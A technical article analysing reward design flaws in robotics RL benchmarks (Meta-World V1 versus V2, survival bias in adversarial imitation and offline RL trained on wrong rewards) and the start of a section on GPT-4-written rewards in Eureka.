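The designers adapted this reward to other tasks by deleting steps. For a task that only required reaching a point, they kept the part about moving to the goal and dropped the rest. The adapted rewards worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others, optimising the reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. In those cases, the reward was misspecified if the highest-scoring behaviour failed the task, but the agents may instead have got stuck before learning that behaviour.

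Steps 3 and 4 caused problems of their own. Step 4 rewards a high arc even when nothing is in the way. Step 3 makes the reward depend on the past, so an arm that has grasped and dropped the object can earn a different reward from one that has never touched it, even if the two scenes look identical to the agent. No value estimate based on the current scene can then be right for both.

*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) reports that Meta-World's developers rewrote the reward functions because users had complained about them on GitHub. It gives the new rewards as the reason its baseline scores differ from those first published for Meta-World.

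### Bounded constraints in V2

The designers had four aims for V2:

- PPO should reach a high success rate on every task within 20 million steps.
- The reward should not dictate movements that the success test does not require, such as rising to avoid an obstacle.
- Rewards should have similar scales in all tasks.
- The reward should depend only on the current state.

They could not fully meet the first three together. PPO reached a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

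Each V2 reward consists of "fuzzy" constraints, such as the gripper being close to the object. Like the tolerances in the DeepMind Control Suite, they equal 1 when satisfied and shrink towards 0 otherwise. To require two constraints a and b together, the designers used the Hamacher product,

H(a, b) = ab / (a + b − ab).

If a is 1, the Hamacher product of a and b is b, so a satisfied constraint no longer affects the reward. Ordinary multiplication has this property too, but it gives less reward for partial progress. When both constraints are at 0.1, multiplication gives 0.01 and the Hamacher product gives 0.053, so an arm that has barely started still receives a usable signal. The designers used a weighted sum where meeting either of two conditions was enough.

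Finally, they multiplied the result by 10, because PPO seemed to learn better with a maximum reward of 10 than with a maximum of 1. On the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success, while the V2 reward ranges from 0 to 10.

### Reward scale when one network learns many tasks

A single-task agent can handle large rewards with suitable settings, but in multi-task learning, differences between tasks make this difficult. Most of the multi-task methods discussed here build on SAC, which trains a value network to predict the return of each action. They train this network by minimising its squared prediction errors, summed over all tasks.

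Suppose the reward is 1,200 per step for solving task A and 10 per step for solving task B, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network's predictions for both tasks are 1% too low.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step once solved | 1,200 | 10 |
| Correct value, reward / (1 − γ) | 120,000 | 1,000 |
| Error of 1% | 1,200 | 10 |
| Squared error | 1,440,000 | 100 |

The network's relative error is the same for both tasks, but task A accounts for more than 99.99% of the loss. An update pushes the prediction for A 120 times as hard as the prediction for B, and because the tasks share most of the network, improving the prediction for A may worsen the one for B. SAC trains its policy to choose actions with high predicted values, so task A also dominates the policy's training. Multiplying every task's reward by 120 would not cause this imbalance, because each task's share of the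 loss would stay the same.

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) describes the V2 rewards in its later revision. It warns there that a difference in reward scale can make an algorithm favour the task with larger rewards, even if the two reward functions have the same best policy.

McLean and colleagues tested whether V2 helped by training a basic multi-task version of SAC, with a separate output layer for each task, on both sets of rewards. With V2, the value network's loss was much lower and the success rate was higher. They conclude that the network predicts values more accurately when the tasks' rewards have similar scales.

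The lower loss is weak evidence for this, because it is measured in squared units of reward. Dividing all rewards by 120 would cut the loss by a factor of 14,400 even if the relative errors stayed the same. The higher success rate is better evidence, but V2 also removed the dependence on the past and the unnecessary movements. Training on V1 with each task's reward divided by its own maximum would isolate the effect of scale.

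Some multi-task learning code already rescaled rewards during training. *PaCo* (2022) reports better results on V2 after removing a reward normaliser from earlier code. This is consistent with V2 having made the normaliser unnecessary, but it doesn't show how much the normaliser had helped on V1.

### Five methods under both rewards

McLean and colleagues then compared that basic version of SAC with four specialised methods:

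- Soft Modularization sends each task through its own weighted combination of shared network modules.
- PaCo builds each task's network as a weighted mix of shared sets of parameters.
- MOORE combines several encoders and forces them to represent the scene in different ways.
- PCGrad changes the updates to the network when two tasks pull it in opposing directions.

They used the settings from each method's original publication, trained every method ten times on each reward version, and tested it on 50 goal positions per task. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the published scores as McLean and colleagues list them.

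| Tasks and reward | Soft Modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, published score | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, rerun on V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, rerun on V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, published score | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, rerun on V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, rerun on V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

When both algorithms train on the same rewards, Soft Modularization beats MOORE on ten tasks, by 1.7 points with the V2 rewards and by 10 with V1. The published scores put MOORE ahead by 16.9 points, but its score came from V2 and Soft Modularization's from V1.

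The reversal on V2 is too small to establish which method is better. MOORE's published runs had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so an average over ten runs has a standard error of about 1.8 points. But MOORE's large lead does disappear in the reruns.

On 50 tasks the result is unclear, because *Meta-World+* gives two different V2 scores for MOORE. The table above uses 65.3, which makes the two methods level. A second table, which compares the reruns with the original publications, gives 72.0, which would keep MOORE about six points ahead. The text describes the methods as "on par", so McLean and colleagues probably meant 65.3.

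Their table contradicts their claim that V1 holds methods back even more on 50 tasks than on ten. Moving from V1 to V2 adds fewer points on 50 tasks than on ten for all three methods: 39.8 compared with 47.4 for PaCo, 4.1 compared with 21.8 for MOORE, and 5.2 compared with 13.5 for Soft Modularization.

### What the original papers reported

McLean and colleagues attribute the published scores to *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo, 2023), which introduced MOORE. That paper lists Soft Modularization at 63.0 on ten tasks, not 71.8, and has no score for it on 50 tasks.

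The figures of 71.8 and 61.0 come from *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization* (2020), which averaged three training runs on the V1 tasks. They are for two different networks, a shallow one that did best on ten tasks and a deep one that did best on 50.

Hendawy and colleagues copied the 63.0 for Soft Modularization from *PaCo*, along with the other baselines. The PaCo team knew that earlier results came from V1 or from tasks with fixed goals, and had rerun the older methods on V2. The MOORE paper therefore compared all methods on V2, where MOORE led Soft Modularization by 25.7 points.

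Soft Modularization scored 63.0 on V2 in the PaCo team's reruns and 84.9 in those of McLean and colleagues, a difference of 21.9 points under the same reward version. Switching from V1 to V2 changed its score by only 13.5 points. Differences in code, settings or evaluation must therefore have mattered at least as much as the reward in this case, which changes the explanation for MOORE's lead. The warning about mixed versions still applies to comparisons of the original 71.8 with MOORE's 88.7.

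McLean and colleagues give PaCo's published score as 85.4 in one table and 71.6 in the other. Both numbers come from *PaCo*. The full method, which ignores any task whose loss exceeds 3,000 and resets that task's mixing weights, scored 85.4, while a version without these safeguards scored 71.6. The rerun's score of 73.6 is close to that of the version without safeguards and about 12 points below that of the full method.

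PaCo was designed for V2, and its very low V1 score of 26.2 may have more to do with these safeguards than with the method's main idea. In the earlier example, a 1% error on task A produced a squared error of 1,440,000, far above the threshold of 3,000, so the program would keep switching off the tasks with the largest rewards. Without the safeguards, those tasks could overwhelm the shared parameters.

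The way researchers average their runs also affects the reported success rate. The runs without safeguards ended with success rates from 28% to 90%. *PaCo* reports plain means, but McLean and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If seven of ten runs ended at 90% and three at 28%, the plain mean would be 71% and the interquartile mean about 80%.

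### The PCGrad score that nobody could reproduce

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which introduced PCGrad, states that the method solved all ten MT10 tasks and about 70% of the MT50 tasks. McLean and colleagues list PCGrad's published scores as 90 on MT10 and 70 on MT50, but their own runs on V1 reached 70.5 and 45.8. They suggest that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

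*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations* (2021) reports success rates for PCGrad of 72% on ten tasks and 50% on 50 tasks, averaged over ten runs on V1. It also describes two ways Meta-World scores can be too high. Researchers often report the best success rate reached at any point in training, so testing an agent more often gives it more chances at a lucky result. A score based on only a few runs can also be high by chance. The basic SAC method with separate output layers averaged 61% over ten runs, while the original Meta-World paper had reported 88% from a single run.

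The goal positions are another possible explanation. Originally, each multi-task test kept its goals in fixed positions, whereas McLean and colleagues varied them. In the PaCo team's reruns on V2, PCGrad scored 81.8% with fixed goals and 61.7% with random ones. That 20-point difference is about as large as the gap McLean and colleagues were trying to explain. A lost version of the benchmark may still have contributed, but nobody can test that now.

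### Meta-learning results

McLean and colleagues repeated the comparison with two standard meta-learning methods. MAML learns starting parameters that a few updates can adapt to a new task. RL² gives its network the history of observations, actions and rewards, so the network can adapt its behaviour without changing its parameters.

MAML's performance did not differ significantly between the V1 and V2 reward functions, and neither result differed significantly from that of RL² on V2. RL² did much worse on V1. A comparison on V1 would therefore favour MAML, while one on V2 would show no significant difference between the two methods.

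The likely reason is that RL² receives the rewards as inputs. On V1 those inputs could reach about 1,200, and the implementation did not rescale them. Both methods otherwise avoid the problem with the value network because they estimate future reward with a linear function, refitted to each batch of experience. This keeps the signal that trains the policy small whatever the size of the rewards.

This result limits the general lesson about scale, because large and unequal rewards harm only the algorithms that feed raw rewards into a network or train one network to predict returns of very different sizes.

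### How the scores spread

The developers gave the individual tasks new version numbers but kept the names MT10 and MT50 for the sets, and papers on multi-task learning usually report one average score per set. The benchmark's 2019 conference paper used V1, and its 2021 revision, under the same title, used V2. Basic multi-task SAC scored 39.5% on ten tasks in the conference paper, according to *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, and 68.3% in the revision by Yu and colleagues. Differences in averaging may explain part of the gap, but readers can't tell from a citation of *Meta-World* alone which reward function was used.

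The MOORE paper copied its baselines from *PaCo*, including a Soft Modularization score that later reruns beat by more than 20 points. It labels the copied MT50 results "20M", although *PaCo* reports them after 100 million steps in total. *Meta-World+* criticises the practice of copying scores, but attributes the 71.8 to the wrong paper.

McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers run their own baselines, which takes a lot of computing time. Their MT50 experiments took about 25 hours on an NVIDIA A100 processor. If that is the time for one run, ten runs of five methods would take 1,250 hours for each reward version. To shorten this, they added MT25, a set of 25 tasks that takes about half as long. It contains 12 tasks that agents had solved when training on MT50 and 13 that they had not.

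Rerunning baselines, as McLean and colleagues recommend, is not enough if the reruns are weak. The PaCo team reran its baselines and obtained only 63.0 for Soft Modularization. A useful check is to reproduce the original score on the original reward before moving to the new one. McLean and colleagues did this and got 71.4 against a published 71.8.

That check is possible because V1 was restored instead of being replaced by a third set of rewards. Users now choose a version with the reward_func_version setting. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* page, any paper with task names ending in "v1" used the V1 rewards, and any with names ending in "v2" used the V2 rewards. This rule doesn't work for new papers, because the current tasks have names such as reach-v3 and accept either reward, so authors need to state the setting as well as the task name.

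### Whether V2 favours some algorithms

The designers kept adding constraints to a task's V2 reward until PPO performed as well as they wanted, and they chose a maximum reward of 10 partly because it suited PPO. This kind of tuning can lead to reward overfitting.

There is little sign that the V2 rewards gave PPO an advantage in multi-task learning. In the V2 results of Yu and colleagues, multi-task PPO solved 30.5% of MT10 and 35.4% of MT50, compared with 68.3% and 38.5% for multi-task SAC. The designers tuned the rewards on one task at a time, so a reward that suits PPO on a single task may not help it learn 50 tasks together. A bias towards PPO also would not obviously change the order of the five methods in *Meta-World+*, since all of them used SAC.

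The decision to equalise reward scales probably had more influence on the rankings. The designers wanted to play down unequal scales as a difficulty, which removes an advantage from methods that can handle them. PCGrad is an example. When the updates g₁ and g₂ for two tasks conflict, with an angle φ between them, PCGrad replaces their sum with

(1 − cos φ · ‖g₂‖/‖g₁‖) g₁ + (1 − cos φ · ‖g₁‖/‖g₂‖) g₂.

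Suppose that g₁ has length 1, g₂ has length 120 because its task has larger rewards, and cos φ = −0.5. PCGrad multiplies g₁ by 61 and g₂ by 1.004, which leaves g₂ only about twice as long as g₁ instead of 120 times as long. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves more generally that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the tasks' losses at every update.

Soft Modularization also reweights the tasks as it trains, and its success rate on ten tasks fell sharply when its developers removed this feature. These two methods led on V1 with ten tasks, at 71.4% and 70.5%, while MOORE reached 61.4%. On V2, MOORE nearly matched Soft Modularization. We would expect this if V1 favored methods that can balance tasks of different scales.

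Balancing scales can explain only part of the ranking, because the 50-task results fit that explanation less well. On V1, PCGrad scored 45.8% across the 50 tasks, far below MOORE's 61.2%, although McLean and colleagues write that PCGrad and Soft Modularization outperformed the other methods.

V2 is better than V1 for testing whether methods can share skills between tasks, because its rewards have fewer known faults and every method that McLean and colleagues tested in multi-task learning did better on it. But V2 is a poor test of how a method handles tasks whose rewards differ greatly in size. Researchers could test that by multiplying each task's V2 reward by a different known factor. This would restore V1's unequal scales without its unnecessary movements or its dependence on the past, and would show whether the ranking of algorithms changes with scale.

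## Imitation and offline learning results that the reward did not cause

The Meta-World comparisons were flawed because agents had trained on different rewards. In imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning, agents have scored well on robotics benchmarks with rewards that contained no information about the task. The useful information came from the rules for ending an episode or from the recorded data, but it is easy to credit the algorithm for the result.

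### Rewards from a discriminator

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. It does not train on the benchmark's reward, which researchers use only to score the result. Adversarial imitation learning, of which GAIL is the best-known method, trains two networks against each other, the agent's policy and a discriminator. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent trains on a reward that rises with D, the discriminator trains on the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

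Researchers have mainly used three formulas to turn D into a reward:

- −log(1 − D), which is never negative;
- log D, which is never positive;
- log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the three rewards are not interchangeable when episodes can end early, even though all three rise with D. The usual implementations count the reward after an episode ends as zero. A reward that is always positive therefore acts as a survival bonus, whatever the discriminator has learned, and one that is always negative encourages the agent to end the episode.

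### A three-state example

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal that ends the episode. The expert moves from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes back from s₂ to s₁ once before finishing, making four moves instead of two. With a perfectly trained discriminator, D depends on how often the expert and the agent make each move.

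| Move | Share of the expert's moves | Share of the agent's moves | D | Reward, −log₁₀(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.301 |
| s₂ back to s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.477 |

The example uses base-10 logarithms, but another base would only multiply all the rewards by the same factor. With γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are

- expert's path: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.773;
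- path with the detour: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.059.

The detour earns 37% more, although the discriminator correctly identifies the backward move as one the expert never makes. The expert's path would earn more only if the reward for the first move were less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for the last one. That limit is 0.0096 here, and the actual reward for the first move is 0.301. With these rewards, the expert's path earns more only if γ is below about 0.73, much lower than the values researchers normally use.

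Training the discriminator further doesn't remove the problem. If the agent copies the expert exactly, D is 0.5 for both of the expert's moves. As long as the backward move still gets zero reward, a detour gives a higher return than the expert's path whenever γ is above 0.618. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived the same threshold for an agent that alternates forever between expert and non-expert actions.

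The formula log D has the opposite fault, because a Hopper can limit its negative reward by falling over, which ends the episode. The third formula can cause the same behaviour early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the clumsy agent from the expert and nearly every reward is negative.

### Scores without any imitation

To find out how much a positive reward achieves alone, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with a discriminator fixed at D = 0.5 for every state and action. The agent therefore earned the same positive reward at every step and had no access to demonstrations. Its return under the benchmark's own reward was about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's but higher than that of behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's recorded actions.

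The robot may not have hopped at all, because Hopper's survival bonus is 1 per step and a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps also scores about 1,000. Behavioural cloning was also at a disadvantage, because the experiments used only every twentieth step of each demonstration. Kostrikov and colleagues note that it is competitive with GAIL when given complete demonstrations. The result still gives a baseline for Hopper. If an imitation method uses this positive reward, reaching a third of the expert's return is not evidence that it has imitated the expert.

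An agent trained on the same reward, −log(1 − D), failed completely on two tasks that it should have finished quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations. In these tasks, a simulated arm had to reach one of three blocks or push one block next to another. By contrast, Jena and colleagues found that an untrained discriminator with the negative formula was enough for an agent to learn the task in simple gridworlds where the only way to end an episode was to reach the goal.

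### A learned reward for the ending

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by no longer assuming that the return after an episode ends is zero. After each termination, they add an artificial "absorbing" state that leads only to itself. The discriminator is trained on this state in both the expert's and the agent's episodes, and learns a reward for it as for any other state.

In the three-state example, suppose D is 0.5 in the absorbing state, so the agent earns 0.301 per step there forever. The expert's path then has a return of 30.28, and the detour has a return of 29.98. Going back still earns a little extra, but the agent starts collecting the absorbing state's reward two steps later.

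With this repair, the arm learned both block tasks quickly. But the published algorithm also uses log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, so some of the improvement over the failed agent may come from the change of formula rather than the new treatment of episode endings.

Jena and colleagues object that the repair treats all endings alike. In one of their gridworlds, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava, and both lead to the same absorbing state. An agent that touches lava can then collect the reward for finishing. In their gridworlds with several possible endings, agents with the repair learned inferior policies. Jena and colleagues recommend using the third formula, whose rewards can be positive or negative, and omitting the absorbing state.

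That formula did badly on the standard robot tasks in Wang and Li (2021), *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*. They compared eight formulas, using PPO and five expert demonstrations per task. The table gives the results for four of the formulas, on a scale where the expert scores about 1.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
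| −log(1 − D), never negative | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| e^D, between 1 and 2.72 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D, never positive | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

The choice of formula hardly matters in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode has the same length, but it determines whether the agent learns anything in the other three tasks, where a fall ends the episode. A researcher who tested one method with the first formula and a competing method with the last would see a very large difference on Hopper that had nothing to do with how well either discriminator recognised expert behaviour.

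The e^D row shows that a positive reward is not sufficient either. This formula gives a reward of at least 1 per step for any behaviour and at most 1.72 more for resembling the expert, and agents trained with it fell far short of the expert in all three tasks. The agents that matched the expert must have learned something from the discriminator, so the survival bonus explains only part of their success.

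In Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, staying upright is part of the task, so a bias towards survival helps the agent and looks like good imitation. Wang and Li conclude from these tasks that the bias may be less common than others had thought, but the tasks could hardly have revealed it.

### The seals environments

Another approach is to change the benchmark so that episode endings give the agent no information about the reward. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes environments for methods that learn from demonstrations or human feedback. They include MuJoCo tasks altered to remove "side channels", which are sources of information about the reward other than the demonstrations or feedback, such as episode endings. According to *imitation* (2022), which presents a library of imitation learning algorithms, the seals versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker2d continue after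 a fall. They also include the robot's position in the observation, because an agent can't learn to value forward movement that it can't observe.

The positive reward formula no longer acts as a survival bonus when episodes have a fixed length. The absorbing-state repair is less effective because, as the imitation library's page *Limitations on Horizon Length* notes, it leaves the leak in place and only lets all algorithms exploit it equally. The page recommends testing only on tasks with fixed-length episodes.

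The seals set also contains small diagnostic tasks, which *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) used to test existing programs. In two of these tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the ten steps run out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should use all ten steps, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode early.

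Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on both tasks, 15 times each. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. On a benchmark with only one of these tasks, the implementations' built-in preferences for continuing or ending the episode would have looked like differences in their ability to imitate.

They also tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of short recordings. The program compared recordings of equal length and ignored endings, so in these two tasks both recordings in a pair always had the same total reward. The program therefore learned nothing from them and kept its initial random reward. Some runs still reached expert level because the random reward happened to be higher for the right behaviour.

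These experiments show that the bias exists and differs between programs, but not how much of a published Hopper score came from it, because Freire and colleagues ran only the diagnostic tasks. To measure that, one could train the same methods on the ordinary Hopper and on the seals version, using demonstrations from the same expert.

### Offline learning with the wrong reward

Offline agents learn from recordings that include the benchmark's reward for each step, so we might expect errors in the reward to matter more. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* with three replacements for the recorded rewards: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed, so that good steps looked bad.

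"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about actions missing from the data. IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners. Decision Transformer instead predicts which action would follow if the episode were to reach a requested return. The data covered three robots from D4RL, with five sets of recordings each, and 15 Meta-World tasks.

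The table gives ATAC's scores on some of the D4RL sets, averaged over ten training runs. An expert scores about 100 on this scale. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained agent, and "medium-replay" recordings come from many different stages of training. Before training on the wrong rewards for Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the steps on which the robot fell. The "true, no falls" column shows scores from training on the true reward with the same steps deleted, so it is the fairer comparison.

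| Recordings | Cloning | True | True, no falls | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
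| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper's medium dataset, ATAC performed slightly better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true one, and far better than behavior cloning. On the expert dataset, the choice of reward made almost no difference to ATAC's performance.

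In the top row, reversing the reward raised the score from 5.6 to 30.5, but deleting the falls accounts for about half of that increase. The Hopper trained on the reversed reward also stayed up for 959 steps on average, and its score was a little under a third of an expert's, which is about what a robot would get by standing still and collecting its survival bonus. This agent had probably learned to balance, and it earned a respectable score through the benchmark's hand-written bonus.

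### Pessimism and biased data

Li and colleagues explain these results by a combination of pessimism in the algorithm and bias in the data.

If an offline agent's value estimates for untried actions are too high, nothing will correct them, so most offline algorithms deliberately estimate low. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, trained on any reward r̃, approximately solves the problem

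maximise the return under r̃, subject to never leaving the states and actions in the data.

The proof covers all rewards that agree with r̃ on the recorded steps but differ elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to do reasonably well under all of them, including one that gives a huge penalty for leaving the data, so it behaves as if that penalty were real. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct", but it keeps the agent in familiar states and does not necessarily protect the robot.

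The effect can be strong with ATAC's settings. The program can assign values as low as −2/(1 − γ), which is −200 when γ = 0.99, or lower if the data contains rewards below −1. When all rewards are zero, behaviour that stays within the recordings is worth 0, while behaviour that leads out of them may be valued as low as −200.

The second factor is data in which staying close to the recorded behavior means doing the task well. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls, so long recordings come from robots that stayed up, and in the medium set the score is almost proportional to the recording's length. With the falls deleted, a recording ends just before the robot hits the ground. A pessimistic agent avoids points with no recorded continuation, so in practice it avoids falling.

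Episode lengths support this explanation. Hopper's medium recordings last 457 steps on average. The ATAC agent stayed up for 808 steps when trained on the true reward and for nearly all 1,000 when trained on zeros. In Walker2d, the agent trained on zeros also stayed up slightly longer than the one trained on the true reward, but it scored ten points less, so here training on the true reward seems to have made the robot move faster.

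Li and colleagues introduced a similar bias into the Meta-World data by changing the tasks so that episodes ended on success, while failed attempts were cut off after 500 steps. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about what follows a time-out, but what follows a success is certain. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of attempts with the true reward and 83% to 92% with the wrong ones, compared with 58% for cloning. In the unmodified tasks, every episode lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally lacks this bias.

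### Where the effect fails

The medium-replay recordings contain many ways to stay upright, some of them slow. Pessimism does not determine which of these the agent learns, and scores with wrong rewards fall well below scores with the true reward. More varied data therefore makes the reward more important, although researchers often consider variety a strength in a dataset.

HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so the agent can't learn anything from their length. With wrong rewards, ATAC matched behavior cloning on the medium recordings. On the mixture of medium and expert recordings, it scored about half as much as with the true reward, because an agent can stay within that data by copying the medium recordings.

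CQL seems to fail in a different way. On Walker2d's medium recordings, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were deleted, so the deletion caused most of the drop. On HalfCheetah's medium recordings, which had no falls to delete, CQL behaved much like ATAC, scoring 57.2 with the true reward and about 43 with each wrong one.

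The agents trained with wrong rewards also had some indirect help from the true reward. For every combination of dataset and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of an algorithm (Decision Transformer had none to tune) and kept the one that scored best on the actual task. They then reran that setting with new random seeds. This removes the luck of individual runs, but the degree of pessimism was still chosen using the true score, a choice that someone with only the wrong reward could not have made.

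### Learned rewards that looked as good as the true one

An earlier group had noticed the effect while working on a method that learns a reward from human preferences. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes replacing D4RL's rewards with zeros or with their average. The final version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), gives detailed results for the AWR algorithm.

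AWR copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better results than expected. If every reward is zero, all actions get the same weight and AWR becomes ordinary cloning. On HalfCheetah's medium recordings, its return was 4,096 with the true reward, 3,984 with the average reward and 3,898 with zeros. In a maze task whose recordings show a ball travelling to random places, the scores were 134.6, 30.5 and 34.5, in the same order. The agent needs the reward there because it can't tell from the recordings which place is the goal.

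Whether the reward caused a result matters when trying to show that a learned reward is good. Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which pairs of recordings a person should judge. They scaled the scores so that the true reward gave 100 and a random policy gave 0.

| Recordings | Five learned rewards | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 94 to 103 | 95 |
| Maze, medium size | 44 to 86 | below 0 |

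All five methods look excellent on HalfCheetah, but so does training with a reward of zero. Only the maze results show which methods are good and which are poor.

Shin and colleagues therefore kept only datasets on which a trivial reward caused a drop of about 20% or more. HalfCheetah's random recordings narrowly passed this test, even though the returns were only 11 with the true reward and −48 with a reward of zero, and a competent runner earns thousands. The test also can't distinguish data that makes the reward unnecessary from data on which the algorithm fails. On HalfCheetah's expert recordings, AWR earned 468 with the true reward and 493 with zero reward. Both are far below its returns on the medium recordings, so the similar scores don't show that the expert data made the reward unnecessary.

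### Wrong rewards as a control

The mistake in all these cases is to conclude from a high score that the method learned from its reward. An algorithm that scores 90 on Hopper's medium recordings may be good at maximising reward, or only at staying within the data. When an agent scores the same with true and wrong rewards, we cannot tell from the score whether it used the true reward. It may have done so, since two different policies can earn the same score.

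For the same reason, errors in the hand-written rewards stored with such datasets can go unnoticed. If reversing every reward doesn't lower ATAC's score on Hopper's medium recordings, one misplaced survival bonus per fall is unlikely to change it noticeably.

Li and colleagues propose that researchers train each offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They also suggest a measure of how far the data does the work by itself,

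bias = J* / (J* − J_wrong),

where J* is an estimate of the best possible score and J_wrong is the lowest of the scores with zero, random and reversed rewards. If J_wrong reaches J*, the bias counts as infinite. With J* = 100, ATAC's results give a bias of about 12 for Hopper's medium recordings and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's mixture of medium and expert recordings. The measure depends on the algorithm as well as the data, so a benchmark's designers would have to report it for several algorithms.

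A useful control changes only the reward. If researchers delete falls for the wrong rewards, they should also delete them for the true reward, or they may repeat the misleading result for CQL. They should also choose settings without looking at the true scores of agents trained on wrong rewards. For adversarial imitation, the matching control is a discriminator fixed at 0.5, as in the Hopper experiment.

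Testing three wrong rewards as a control quadruples the number of training runs, and each D4RL run with ATAC took about five and a half hours. One extra run with every reward set to zero would have been enough to expose the problem on Hopper. It is unclear how many offline benchmarks and papers from 2025 and 2026 include such a run. Behavioural cloning cannot replace this run, because on Hopper's medium recordings it scored 53, while ATAC scored 94 with no reward.

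## Hand-written rewards as the baseline for machine-written ones

In 2023 researchers began having language models write reward code, and they usually compared it with the hand-written reward that came with each benchmark. If an error in the hand-written reward keeps agents from doing the task well, a machine-written reward can beat it more easily.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. Their system, also called Eureka, works in rounds:

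1. A script extracts the code that computes the robot's observations, without the existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code and a short description of the task.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some of them crash, but at least one ran in the first round on every task.
3. PPO trains one policy on each working candidate.
4. The program scores each policy by the task metric, such as speed or success rate, and keeps the best candidate.
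5. GPT-4 receives this candidate, with a log of how each of its terms and the task metric changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

A search lasts five rounds, with up to 16 candidates per round. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task and kept the best result, so each final reward was chosen from up to 400 candidates. They then trained five new policies with that reward, took each policy's best score from ten points during training, and averaged the five scores.

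Two rounds of 16 candidates, with revision in between, gave better rewards than a single round of 32. Logging the separate reward terms also helped, and the average score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6% when the log contained only the task metric. The weaker GPT-3.5 wrote worse rewards, but they still matched or beat the human-written ones on most of those tasks.

### The headline figures

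Eureka was tested on nine tasks from Isaac Gym and twenty from Bi-DexHands, in which two robot hands manipulate objects. According to the abstract, it outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

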